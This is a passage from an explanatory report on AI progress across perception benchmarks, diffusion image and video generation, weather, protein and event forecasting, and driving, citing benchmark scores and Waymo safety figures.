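| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 14.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | 34.4% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 49.7% | – |
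| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 14.8% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 49.7% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | – | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | – | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | – | 90.5% |

In the last column, the model can write and run short programs, for example to crop and enlarge part of the picture, measure the colour of a pixel, or search a maze for the way out.

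ZeroBench is a harder test, and people don't find it easy either. It has 100 questions that combine several steps of looking and calculating, all of which leading models failed during its design. All 20 models tested in early 2025 scored 0%. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 each solved 23% of the questions from the picture alone, and 46% and 41% respectively with Python. A question counted as solved if any of five attempts was right.

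### Size, training or tools

Bigger models tend to do better on BabyVision, but not by much. In one family of Qwen models that Chen and colleagues tested, the score rose from 14.6% with 4 billion parameters to 22.2% with 235 billion, though the 8-billion version did slightly worse than the smallest.

Targeted training had a similarly modest effect. Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,400 extra puzzles of the same kinds, with an automatic check of each answer, and its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score on following lines and paths slipped from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers attribute this to a "verbalisation bottleneck", in which a model puts a picture into words before reasoning about it and so loses whatever is hard to describe, such as the exact curve of a line. The training mostly encouraged longer written reasoning, which wouldn't preserve those details.

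Difficulty putting shapes into words can't be the whole explanation, because enlarging the pictures improves scores, and a bigger curve is no easier to describe. Zhan and colleagues enlarged each BabyVision picture according to how much fine detail it contained, without retraining the models, and four models gained between 10 and 24 points. Kimi K3 went from 55% to 74%. Across 29 varied benchmarks, the same change added only 0.7 to 2.7 points on average, and it made little or no difference to most models on ZeroBench. Low resolution therefore seems to be the main obstacle in puzzles about small visual differences, but not in visual questions generally.

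Tools account for most of the rest. With Python, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gained only 4 points (36.5% to 40.5%), while its successor, K2.6, gained nearly 29 (39.8% to 68.5%). The two models were almost equally good from the picture alone, but K2.6 was much better at using programs to examine it, a skill that developers can train with automatic grading. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 may be a similar case.

Looking at an image again also helps when a task takes many steps. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VISTA* that most models encode an image once, before it is clear which details will matter. Their system stores every past image and lets the model enlarge any part. On 25 unfamiliar computer games, adding this memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 70 to 94 out of 100. The benefit seems to come from looking again rather than from the pictures, since the complete system did about as well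 when it received each screen as a grid of numbers.

So the gap on BabyVision has closed mainly through image tools and models that use them well. I doubt the underlying weakness has gone. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% on BabyVision with Python but only 10.6% on *An Exam for Active Observers*, the test with the tangled loops. Within months, Moonshot was regularly reporting BabyVision scores in its model cards, so developers had a good reason to train for it. Stanford HAI also reports that models able to win a gold medal in mathematics still couldn't reliably tell the time. On five benchmarks of fine detail, Kimi K3 took over four minutes per question, with or without tools, which is fine for reading a chart but too slow for tasks like catching a falling cup.

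### How diffusion makes a picture

Most image and video generators use diffusion, a method that learns to remove random noise. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a captioned picture and add a random amount of noise to it.
2. Give the network the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and have it predict the noise.
3. Compare the prediction with the noise that was really added, and adjust the network to reduce the error.

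In a common version, the noisy picture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here x₀ is the original picture, ε is the noise, and a_t falls from nearly 1 (a clean picture) to nearly 0 (pure noise). Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the noise at that point is 0.4, and a_t is 0.25. The noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.87 × 0.4, or about 0.75. Given the noise, we could work backwards to 0.8. The network isn't given the noise, but it can estimate it well from the surrounding pixels and the caption, because real pictures have many regular patterns and noise doesn't.

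To make a new picture, the program starts with random noise. The network uses the requested caption to predict the noise in the picture, and the program removes a little of it. These two steps repeat, often a few dozen times. The first rounds settle the overall layout, and later ones fill in texture. Many systems also make a second prediction without the caption and exaggerate the difference between the two, which makes the picture match the caption more closely. To save computing power, they usually work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end.

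Video works the same way, except that the network removes noise from all the frames of a clip together, so that a red coat in the first second is still red in the last. This takes a lot of computation. An eight-second clip at 24 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels contains about 530 million colour values before compression.

Diffusion complicates the contrast between the two domains because its training has a right answer, which is the noise that was added. Every picture on the internet can supply millions of training examples that a computer can score instantly. But the score only measures how well the network removes noise from existing pictures, not whether a new picture is any good.

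### Judging the results

For finished pictures, the main measure is an Elo rating based on paired votes, like the ratings of chatbots on the Arena leaderboard.

These ratings measure what people like, which is a reasonable aim for a product, but they mix many qualities. An attractive picture can beat an accurate one, and a voter who glances at a clip may not notice a cup passing through a table. Stanford HAI also mentions research suggesting that models rank high on the Arena leaderboard partly because they have been adapted to it. More careful human grading is slower. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the video generator Veo could edit pictures. They had three people judge separately whether each edit was correct and whether anything else had changed. Veo could turn a fire hydrant red, but it also tended to move the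 camera or make people move.

Tests of physical consistency come closer to having a right answer. Physics-IQ, from early 2025, gives a model the beginning of a real filmed event, such as a falling object, and compares the model's continuation with what happened. Models whose videos looked realistic did no better on the physics. Another test shows a ball above some sloping obstacles and asks for a video of it rolling down into one of three containers. A program checks only which container the ball ends up in, so a ball that drifts through a wall could still pass.

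### Quality, length and price

Google announced Veo 2 in December 2024 and Veo 3 in May 2025. In one test, Wiedemer and colleagues prompted both models to line up all the animals in a picture without losing or adding any. Veo 2 did about as well as chance, and Veo 3 succeeded within ten attempts 93% of the time.

Clip length improved more slowly. Both models made eight-second clips in these experiments. Later in 2025, Veo 3.1 could make videos of about two and a half minutes, but only by adding seven seconds at a time to a short clip. In September 2025, Google cut the price of Veo 3 with sound from 75 to 40 cents per second of video. An eight-second clip then cost $3.20, much less than hiring a film crew, though someone who needed ten attempts to get a usable clip would pay $32.

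The bigger change in 2026 was in the kinds of input the models could accept. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, which accept several pictures and videos alongside the written request and can edit or extend existing footage. Users can therefore show a model what they want when they can't describe it.

### Does making video teach a model to see?

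A network that continues a video of a rolling ball has to represent the ball, the floor and the edge of the table in some form. It might therefore learn perception as a by-product, as language models learned translation from predicting text. Wiedemer and colleagues tested this by giving Veo 3 a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, such as to turn all the edges into black outlines. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 informal tasks and 7 measured ones. Veo's training had explicitly covered only one of the perception tasks, removing noise.

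Veo 3 could do many of the other tasks at least some of the time. Its best outlines scored 0.77, against 0.90 for a specialised program. It lost some of those points for outlining leaves that the human annotators hadn't traced. It solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

Success within ten attempts is a generous standard. If every maze were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a 14% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach 78%. Some of the other scores also used the best frame of each video, which nobody can pick out without knowing the answer. Scores also depended on the wording of the prompt, with a gap of 40 to 64 points between the best and worst prompts on a task of completing symmetrical patterns. Veo separated objects from their background better when the prompt asked for a green background than for a white one, perhaps because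 it had learned from a lot of green-screen footage. The model may partly be imitating familiar kinds of video, though that could still involve real perception.

Image generators did much worse on BabyVision's puzzles. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the puzzles so that the model had to draw the answer on the picture, and the best of three generators scored 18.3%. None of the three ever solved a maze or traced a line correctly. The kind of maze may matter, since in Wiedemer and colleagues' tests an image generator matched Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed every irregular one.

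Later work has extended the idea to other tasks. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes video generators outlining anatomical structures in CT scans and predicting later phases of a scan. Hochlehnert and colleagues asked whether the models could also learn visual tasks from examples, including an artificial scrambling of a picture's colours. Given a full written description of the scrambling rule, Gemini Omni 1.1 did no better than if it had left the picture unchanged. A single example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 ways they presented it, and four examples usually reduced it further.

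An example result without the original picture helped nearly as much as the picture and result together. This suggests that the first example mostly shows the model what the output should look like, rather than teaching it the rule. Examples also substantially reduced errors in marking body joints, tracking an object through a video and showing which way surfaces face. Gains were less consistent on tasks that need reasoning, and extra examples sometimes made the results worse because the model mixed parts of one example into another.

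Hochlehnert and colleagues acknowledge that these models still don't match specialised ones. Learning to generate video seems to teach a fair amount of perception, but not yet enough to replace systems trained for it. Video generation may matter more where a model has to anticipate what happens next, which is why some robot policies build on video prediction.

### What holds each domain back

Perception is limited most by fine spatial detail. Correct answers are plentiful, and developers can improve quickly once a test exposes a weakness. More detail takes more compute, because doubling a picture's width and height quadruples its tokens. But compute isn't the main limit, since choosing how much to enlarge each picture worked slightly better than enlarging them all to the same large size, and used 40% fewer tokens.

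Generation has not fallen behind the way a simple version of verifier's law would predict, probably because diffusion models learn so much from ungraded pictures. For still images, the main limit now is reliable grading. Preference votes identify the more attractive picture well, but they help developers little with a picture that looks right but has one wrong detail.

For video, consistency over time is the harder problem, and solving it takes a lot of compute. If the network compares every part of a clip with every other part, doubling the clip's length quadruples the number of comparisons. Generating the video in pieces avoids this growth, but each piece builds on the previous one, including its mistakes.

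Better perception could help with grading. In the drawing version of BabyVision, an AI judge agreed with human graders on 96% of the pictures, but it could compare each picture with a correct human solution. Without that solution, the judge would have had to solve the puzzle itself, including the tangled lines.

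## Predicting weather, proteins and events

Some of the error in prediction comes from uncertainty in the events themselves, and skill can't remove it. A program that miscounts the stripes on a shoe has made an error that a better program could avoid, but a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance may have made no mistake even if the day stays dry. Progress in prediction can therefore slow simply because forecasts are already close to the best possible.

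### The error that skill can't remove

The Brier score measures how good probability forecasts are, and lower scores are better. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A perfect forecaster says 70%, which scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The expected score is

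$$0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$$

A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every event. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, knowing the exact odds improves the expected score by only 0.04. Overconfidence can easily erase that advantage, since a forecast of 90% also gives an expected score of 0.25.

More generally, if the true chance is q and the forecast is p, then

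$$\text{expected score} = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Better forecasting reduces only the second term. The first term is a floor of 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. This floor depends on what anyone could know at the time, so better observations can lower it. Satellites, for example, made the next day's rain much less uncertain.

Luck also makes forecasters hard to compare. Suppose one forecaster says 70% and another says 60% for many events that each have a 70% chance of happening. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.01 per question on average. It takes about 340 independent questions before that lead is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

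### Learning from reconstructed weather

A conventional weather forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the air in each will move, warm and cool. The calculation needs a starting state, but nobody can measure the whole atmosphere at once. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) fills the gaps by combining observations with a recent short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). Meteorologists call the result an analysis. Each forecast uses millions of observations from satellites, aircraft, ships and buoys, according to Snell's *Behind every forecast* (2026).

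A reanalysis does the same for the past, using one modern system throughout to turn decades of patchy measurements into a complete record. ECMWF's current version is ERA5. Its successor, ERA6, will cover more than 75 years, and ECMWF expects the first parts towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of weather data from ERA5. In training, it took the weather at two times six hours apart, predicted the weather six hours after the second, and was adjusted to reduce the error. To forecast ten days ahead, it makes 40 predictions in sequence, using its earlier predictions as input, which takes under a minute on one chip. GraphCast beat ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

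Training a model to minimize average error can blur its forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a weak storm smeared across both paths. GenCast, from 2024, avoids this by using diffusion, the method behind image generators. Each run produces one sharp forecast of a possible future, and repeated runs produce others. If 35 of 50 forecasts predict rain, the chance of rain is about 70%. Meteorologists call such a set of forecasts an ensemble, and GenCast's ensemble was better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures.

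### What weather agencies run now

Weather agencies soon adopted the method. ECMWF's own learned model, AIFS, has been fully operational since 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). Its developers added limits that prevent physically impossible output, such as negative rainfall, and these substantially improved its rain forecasts.

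An ensemble version followed that summer. ECMWF's comparison against weather station readings found that the AI ensemble was better than the physics ensemble for near-ground temperature at all lead times and for rainfall in the first half of the forecast, but worse for near-ground wind speed. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF upgraded its physics and AI systems together and stopped running the experimental outside models, including GraphCast.

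The US weather agency, NOAA, instead trained GraphCast further on its own analyses and put the resulting models into operation in December 2025. NOAA reported that a 16-day forecast used 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based equivalent, and that the AI ensemble stayed skilful for 18 to 24 hours longer. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its five-day forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks were about as accurate as the ECMWF ensemble's forecasts at three and a half days.

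These models still depend on physics models. They learn from a reanalysis, a record of past weather that a physics model helped to build, and most start each forecast from an analysis of current weather made the same way. ECMWF is now testing forecasts made directly from observations, which would remove the need for that starting analysis.

### Extremes and chaos

NOAA's first version was worse than its physics model at predicting how strong tropical cyclones would become. Learned models are generally weak at predicting rare events because the archive contains few examples of them. In a 2025 experiment, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from a model's training data, and the model then failed to forecast category 5 storms. It did better when they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, so it could apply examples from one region to another. But it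 couldn't extrapolate to storms stronger than any in its training data. Physical equations don't have this particular problem, since they apply whether or not a similar storm has happened before.

Training on more examples of cyclones may help. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones learned from a database of past cyclones as well as from global analyses. *WeatherNext* quotes its developers' abstract, which describes its forecasts of track, intensity and size up to 15 days ahead as state-of-the-art. But a database can't include storms stronger than any on record, which a warming climate makes more likely.

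Chaos limits how far ahead weather can be forecast, because small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is no better than the average for the time of year. If errors doubled every two days, halving the starting error would gain two days, and gaining eight would require a 16-fold reduction. In the real atmosphere, errors at the scale of a single cloud grow much faster than that, so reducing the starting error gains less time. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

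Vonich and Hakim challenged that figure in 2025. They adjusted GraphCast's starting states until its forecasts matched what later happened, and found that the forecasts remained skillful for more than 30 days. But nobody could have chosen those starting states in advance. Selz and Craig had also found that another learned model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so a learned model may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

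Forecasts of average conditions can extend further ahead than forecasts for particular days, but they too are improving slowly. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports some progress in forecasts two weeks ahead and less in those for weeks three and four, which it calls "a very challenging forecasting timescale".

### Proteins and the public archive

Predicting a protein's shape involves much less chance. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. For most proteins that hold a stable shape, the sequence of amino acids determines that shape, so a prediction could in principle have almost no error. But nobody could calculate the shape reliably, and finding it in a laboratory could take years.

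Since 1971, biologists have deposited the protein structures they solve in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It held about 170,000 structures by the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. At a commonly quoted $100,000 each, replacing them would cost $17 billion, so an AI company would have been unlikely to create the archive for itself.

The second ingredient was a blind contest called CASP, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures have been solved, or soon will be, but haven't been published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. A team can't succeed by memorising published structures or by choosing a test that favours its method, and everyone can see which methods work.

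AlphaFold 2 also used the sequences of related proteins from other species, which are far more plentiful than solved structures. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. Many such clues together narrow down the shape. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable with experimental accuracy.

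Progress is less complete where these data are thin. A protein with few known relatives gives few clues about which parts touch. RNA also folds, but structures of RNA alone make up only about 1% of the archive. In the 2022 contest, the best RNA predictions came from groups that used older methods and expert judgement rather than deep learning. In 2024, accuracy still depended heavily on whether somebody had already solved a similar structure. Predictions of how a drug molecule sits in a protein also succeed less often as the case becomes less like those in the training data.

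Some proteins also move between several shapes or have no fixed shape. The archive mostly records one static structure for each, so a model trained on it has little data from which to learn how they move.

### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

Forecasts of future events such as elections can't be checked against existing records, so ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, gives language models new questions every two weeks and waits for the outcomes. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, each round has 250 questions from data series, such as whether expected inflation will have risen by a given date, and 250 from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

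The human baseline is a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Newer models have answered different questions, so the researchers adjust each Brier score for question difficulty.

On this adjusted scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 0.131, GPT-4.5 (February 2025) scored 0.101, and superforecasters scored 0.081. Bastani and colleagues calculate that superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement over always answering 50%, and GPT-4.5 had achieved 60%. This calculation assumes that a score of zero is achievable. If the lowest achievable score were a hypothetical 0.06, the shares would be 89% and 78%. The real minimum is unknown because nobody can observe the true chance of a one-off event.

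The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. Early in 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, put the remaining gap between these models and superforecasters at 0.017 points and projected that it would close in November. It seems to have closed sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

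### Is it really parity?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses human forecasts from two years earlier, made by people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

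Another problem is that forecasters can copy market prices. ForecastBench shows them a recent price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much forecasters improved on the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest.

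Dominus also compared the benchmark's own runs of the same models with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. The models in these runs had no access to news, unlike the leading systems, but the results suggest that much of an ordinary model's apparent forecasting skill on market questions came from the people who set the price.

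A live contest on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the old baseline. In spring 2026, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer 99 of the same questions as the bots, and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. It then combined the forecasts of each side's top ten into a team forecast. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means equally good and a negative score means the bots were worse:

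| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from zero. The gap did not narrow over the first four seasons, then mostly closed within a year. Some of this improvement may be luck, because the early scores were very uncertain (the last of them had a 95% interval from about −29 to −11), but two close seasons in a row make a real improvement much more likely. Individual professionals still have an edge. Four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

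The best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers. The evidence that they are better is weak, and will stay weak until many more questions have resolved.

### Forecasting scientific advances

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked the models whether each advance would happen by a certain date, which method would achieve it, how the model would go about it, and when it would appear.

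The models were good at choosing the method. GPT-5.4 picked the right one of four options 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. But the models' average accuracy at predicting whether an advance would happen was close to the 50% expected from guessing, ranging from 46% in materials science to 52% in medicine. GPT-5.4 did no better at this than GPT-4o, which suggests that the two skills don't depend on a single general capability.

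The near-chance result is hard to interpret, though. GPT-5.4 was right about 49% of the advances that came after its training data ended, and about 50% of the earlier ones, which its training data could have covered. Poor foresight therefore can't be the only reason for its low score. Many of the questions depend on a narrow detail, such as whether a certain kind of drug would strengthen the effect of morphine in mice without also affecting breathing. The false versions are altered copies of real findings, and may be hard to tell from the true ones even for a model with knowledge of the field.

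People answered 73% of questions correctly on a sample of 100 advances in AI, while GPT-4o got 52.5% right from the same evidence. This suggests that the questions are answerable. However, the participants answered after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but prior knowledge may still have helped them. GPT-4o was also an old model by then.

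Accuracy on timing differed much more between fields. A forecast scores 1 for the exact month, and the score decays by about 10% for each month of error. The models averaged 0.481 for advances in AI, equivalent to an error of about 7 months. They averaged 0.272 in biology, equivalent to about 13 months, and 0.198 in chemistry, equivalent to about 16. AI advances may be easier to time because some of them are records on public leaderboards, where a model can extend a trend, while findings about cells have no similar trend to extend.

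All six models tended to give dates that were too late. GPT-5.4 expected the morphine result in November 2029, but it came out in December 2025. Some of this bias comes from the test, which included only advances that had appeared by March 2026 and so had no slower ones for which a later date would have been right. A rule that always gave the average publication date scored higher than any of the models.

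### Observations, archives and slow feedback

People can eventually check predictions about weather, proteins and events, but old outcomes are easier to reuse in some of these fields than in others. Developers can train any number of new weather models on past weather, because the only input to a weather model is the state of the air on the chosen day. A language model's training data, however, may include the result of an old election. Its developers therefore need to withhold everything written after the election or ask about events later than the training data. As newer models are trained on more recent data, more past events become unusable as tests.

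More funding also helps each field differently. Laboratories can solve more RNA structures with more money, so the gaps in the protein archive are largely due to cost. More weather stations and satellites reduce the error in the starting state, but chaos makes each additional day of useful forecast harder to gain. For events, a bigger budget pays for more questions, but researchers still have to wait for the outcomes. Many of those questions also depend on the same surprise, such as the outbreak of a war, so 500 of them may provide much less information than 500 independent tests.

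The questions that matter most to decision-makers compare the outcomes of different choices, such as how crime would change if a government cut police budgets rather than leaving them alone. The government can only do one of the two, so only one outcome can be observed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers are now trying the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see both outcomes.

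## Control in games, driving and navigation

In control, each action changes the situation the system faces next, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. One mistake in control can therefore lead to another.

### Feedback and compounding errors

An open-loop controller carries out a plan without checking the results, like a toaster that runs for two minutes however brown the bread is. A closed-loop controller, such as cruise control, adjusts to the results. A car that points one degree off course drifts about 1.7 metres sideways over 100 metres, which is enough to take it out of its lane. If the driver watches the road and keeps correcting the steering, the car hardly drifts.

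Without correction, small error rates add up quickly. Suppose a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and any failure ruins the whole task. Then

$$\text{chance of finishing} = p^n$$

A system that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one that is 99.9% reliable completes them 90% of the time. On a test of single steps, the two systems would differ by less than one percentage point.

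This calculation is too pessimistic if the system can notice its mistakes and undo them. If a robot that fails 1% of its steps can repair nine in ten of those failures, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing rises to 90%. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robots for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), describes a humanoid robot that sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%. At that rate, it would have less than a 1% chance of sorting 100 packages in a row without a mistake. But the job doesn't require an unbroken run, and the robot recovered whenever it struggled. Cooking is less forgiving because a robot that mistimes a step may burn an onion, which it can't undo.

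The calculation can also be too optimistic, because failures aren't always independent. A program trained to imitate good drivers has learned from few examples of a car halfway out of its lane, so a small error can put it in a situation where a larger error is more likely.

### Nearly free practice in games

Games and simulators are the easiest places to learn control, because restarting after a failure takes almost no time or money. OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2 played the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months and beat the world champions in 2019. Simulated robots learn to walk in a similar way, and falling doesn't damage them.

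A system can also succeed at a game with a failure rate that would be unacceptable in driving. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 despite losing one of their five games, but a driverless taxi that crashed on one trip in five would be taken off the road.

The best game programs had huge amounts of practice at one game, but general models don't yet seem to benefit as much from playing. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience, and reported that they struggle to do so.

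### Scaling laws for driving

Real driving supplies far less practice. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of it, all by human safety drivers. That is an enormous collection for the field, but it amounts to about 51 years, roughly a thousandth of the Dota program's practice. The study, from Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo, examined whether driving models improve with scale as predictably as language models do.

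The models work from the output of separate perception software rather than from camera images. This output includes the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. From five seconds of this information, a model predicts how up to eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. It predicts one small movement at a time, much as a language model writes a text one token at a time.

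The researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on seven compute budgets that covered more than a hundredfold range. Within each budget they could spend the compute on a bigger model or on more examples, and they looked for the split with the lowest error. The best model size N and number of examples D grew with compute C roughly as

$$N \propto C^{0.63} \qquad D \propto C^{0.44}$$

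Prediction error fell along a power law, as it does for language models. A developer with ten times the compute should train a model about four times as large on nearly three times as many examples.

For the same compute, though, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and so needed much more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most driving is uneventful, so a training set has to be large to include enough unusual cases. Driving may also need less stored knowledge than language does. A small model is also more practical because it can react quickly on the car's own computer.

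The error began to level off near the largest budgets. This could be a floor like the one in weather forecasting, since nobody can be certain that a pedestrian is about to turn round. The researchers think the more likely cause is their data, which were limited in size, contained overlapping examples and simplified each scene.

Several earlier studies had found that better prediction didn't correlate with better driving. The researchers therefore briefly trained each model further to follow a route, then let it drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible futures and chose one close to the average of the rest, with some preference for making progress. The simulated car carried out only the first tenth of a second of that plan before the model planned again.

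Each scene thus involved 300 decisions. If any bad decision caused failure, a model that was right 99% of the time would complete only 5% of scenes, so success depends heavily on constant replanning to correct mistakes.

As the compute used in the original training rose, the number of failed scenes fell in much the same pattern as the prediction error. This is encouraging because prediction error is easy to measure. Earlier studies had compared models of different designs, while this one changed only the scale. But a scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, got much further than the human driver had, or got much less far. The study combined all three in one total, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was in safety. The range of compute was also too small to establish a scaling law for closed-loop driving.

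The study also found a way to ease the shortage of data. Every trip records the behaviour of many other drivers, and models trained only on that behaviour could predict the Waymo car's movements reasonably well. Ten miles of data on other drivers were as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had reached four cities by the end of 2024. By September 2026 it was in 14, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet add up to at least 3,600 cars, as reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Waymo gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, or 51,000 a day, according to state figures in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record,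 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

By the end of June, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities, regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
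| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The advantage is greatest at junctions, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is smaller for rear-end crashes (88 against 169), which a careful driver can't always avoid.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but independent research also supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reviewed crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The result varied between cities, from 76%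 lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes.

Some of the advantage could come from the cars rather than the driving. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so there is nobody inside to hurt. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off are down by as much as injuries. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, but in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, their injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models.

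The safety advantage has hardly changed as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons, including one from 2024 that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The reduction is now 82%, measured over a distance 38 times as long. This suggests that recent progress has consisted mainly of driving about as safely in many more places, although the software may also have improved, since the mix of cities has changed.

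Those places still have boundaries. Fred Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, describes a large expansion in October that still consisted of adding specified areas to a map. Quartz (2026) notes that the safety data come only from urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand. The safety comparison leaves out freeways, where the cars have driven relatively little, and none of its five cities gets much snow, although Denver, which opened to riders in September, does. When a car meets something it can't interpret, it can ask remote staff for information. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

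### Why a low fatality rate is hard to prove

The table has no separate row for deaths because they are too rare. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives the US average as 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. A car several times as dangerous could still drive millions of miles without a death.

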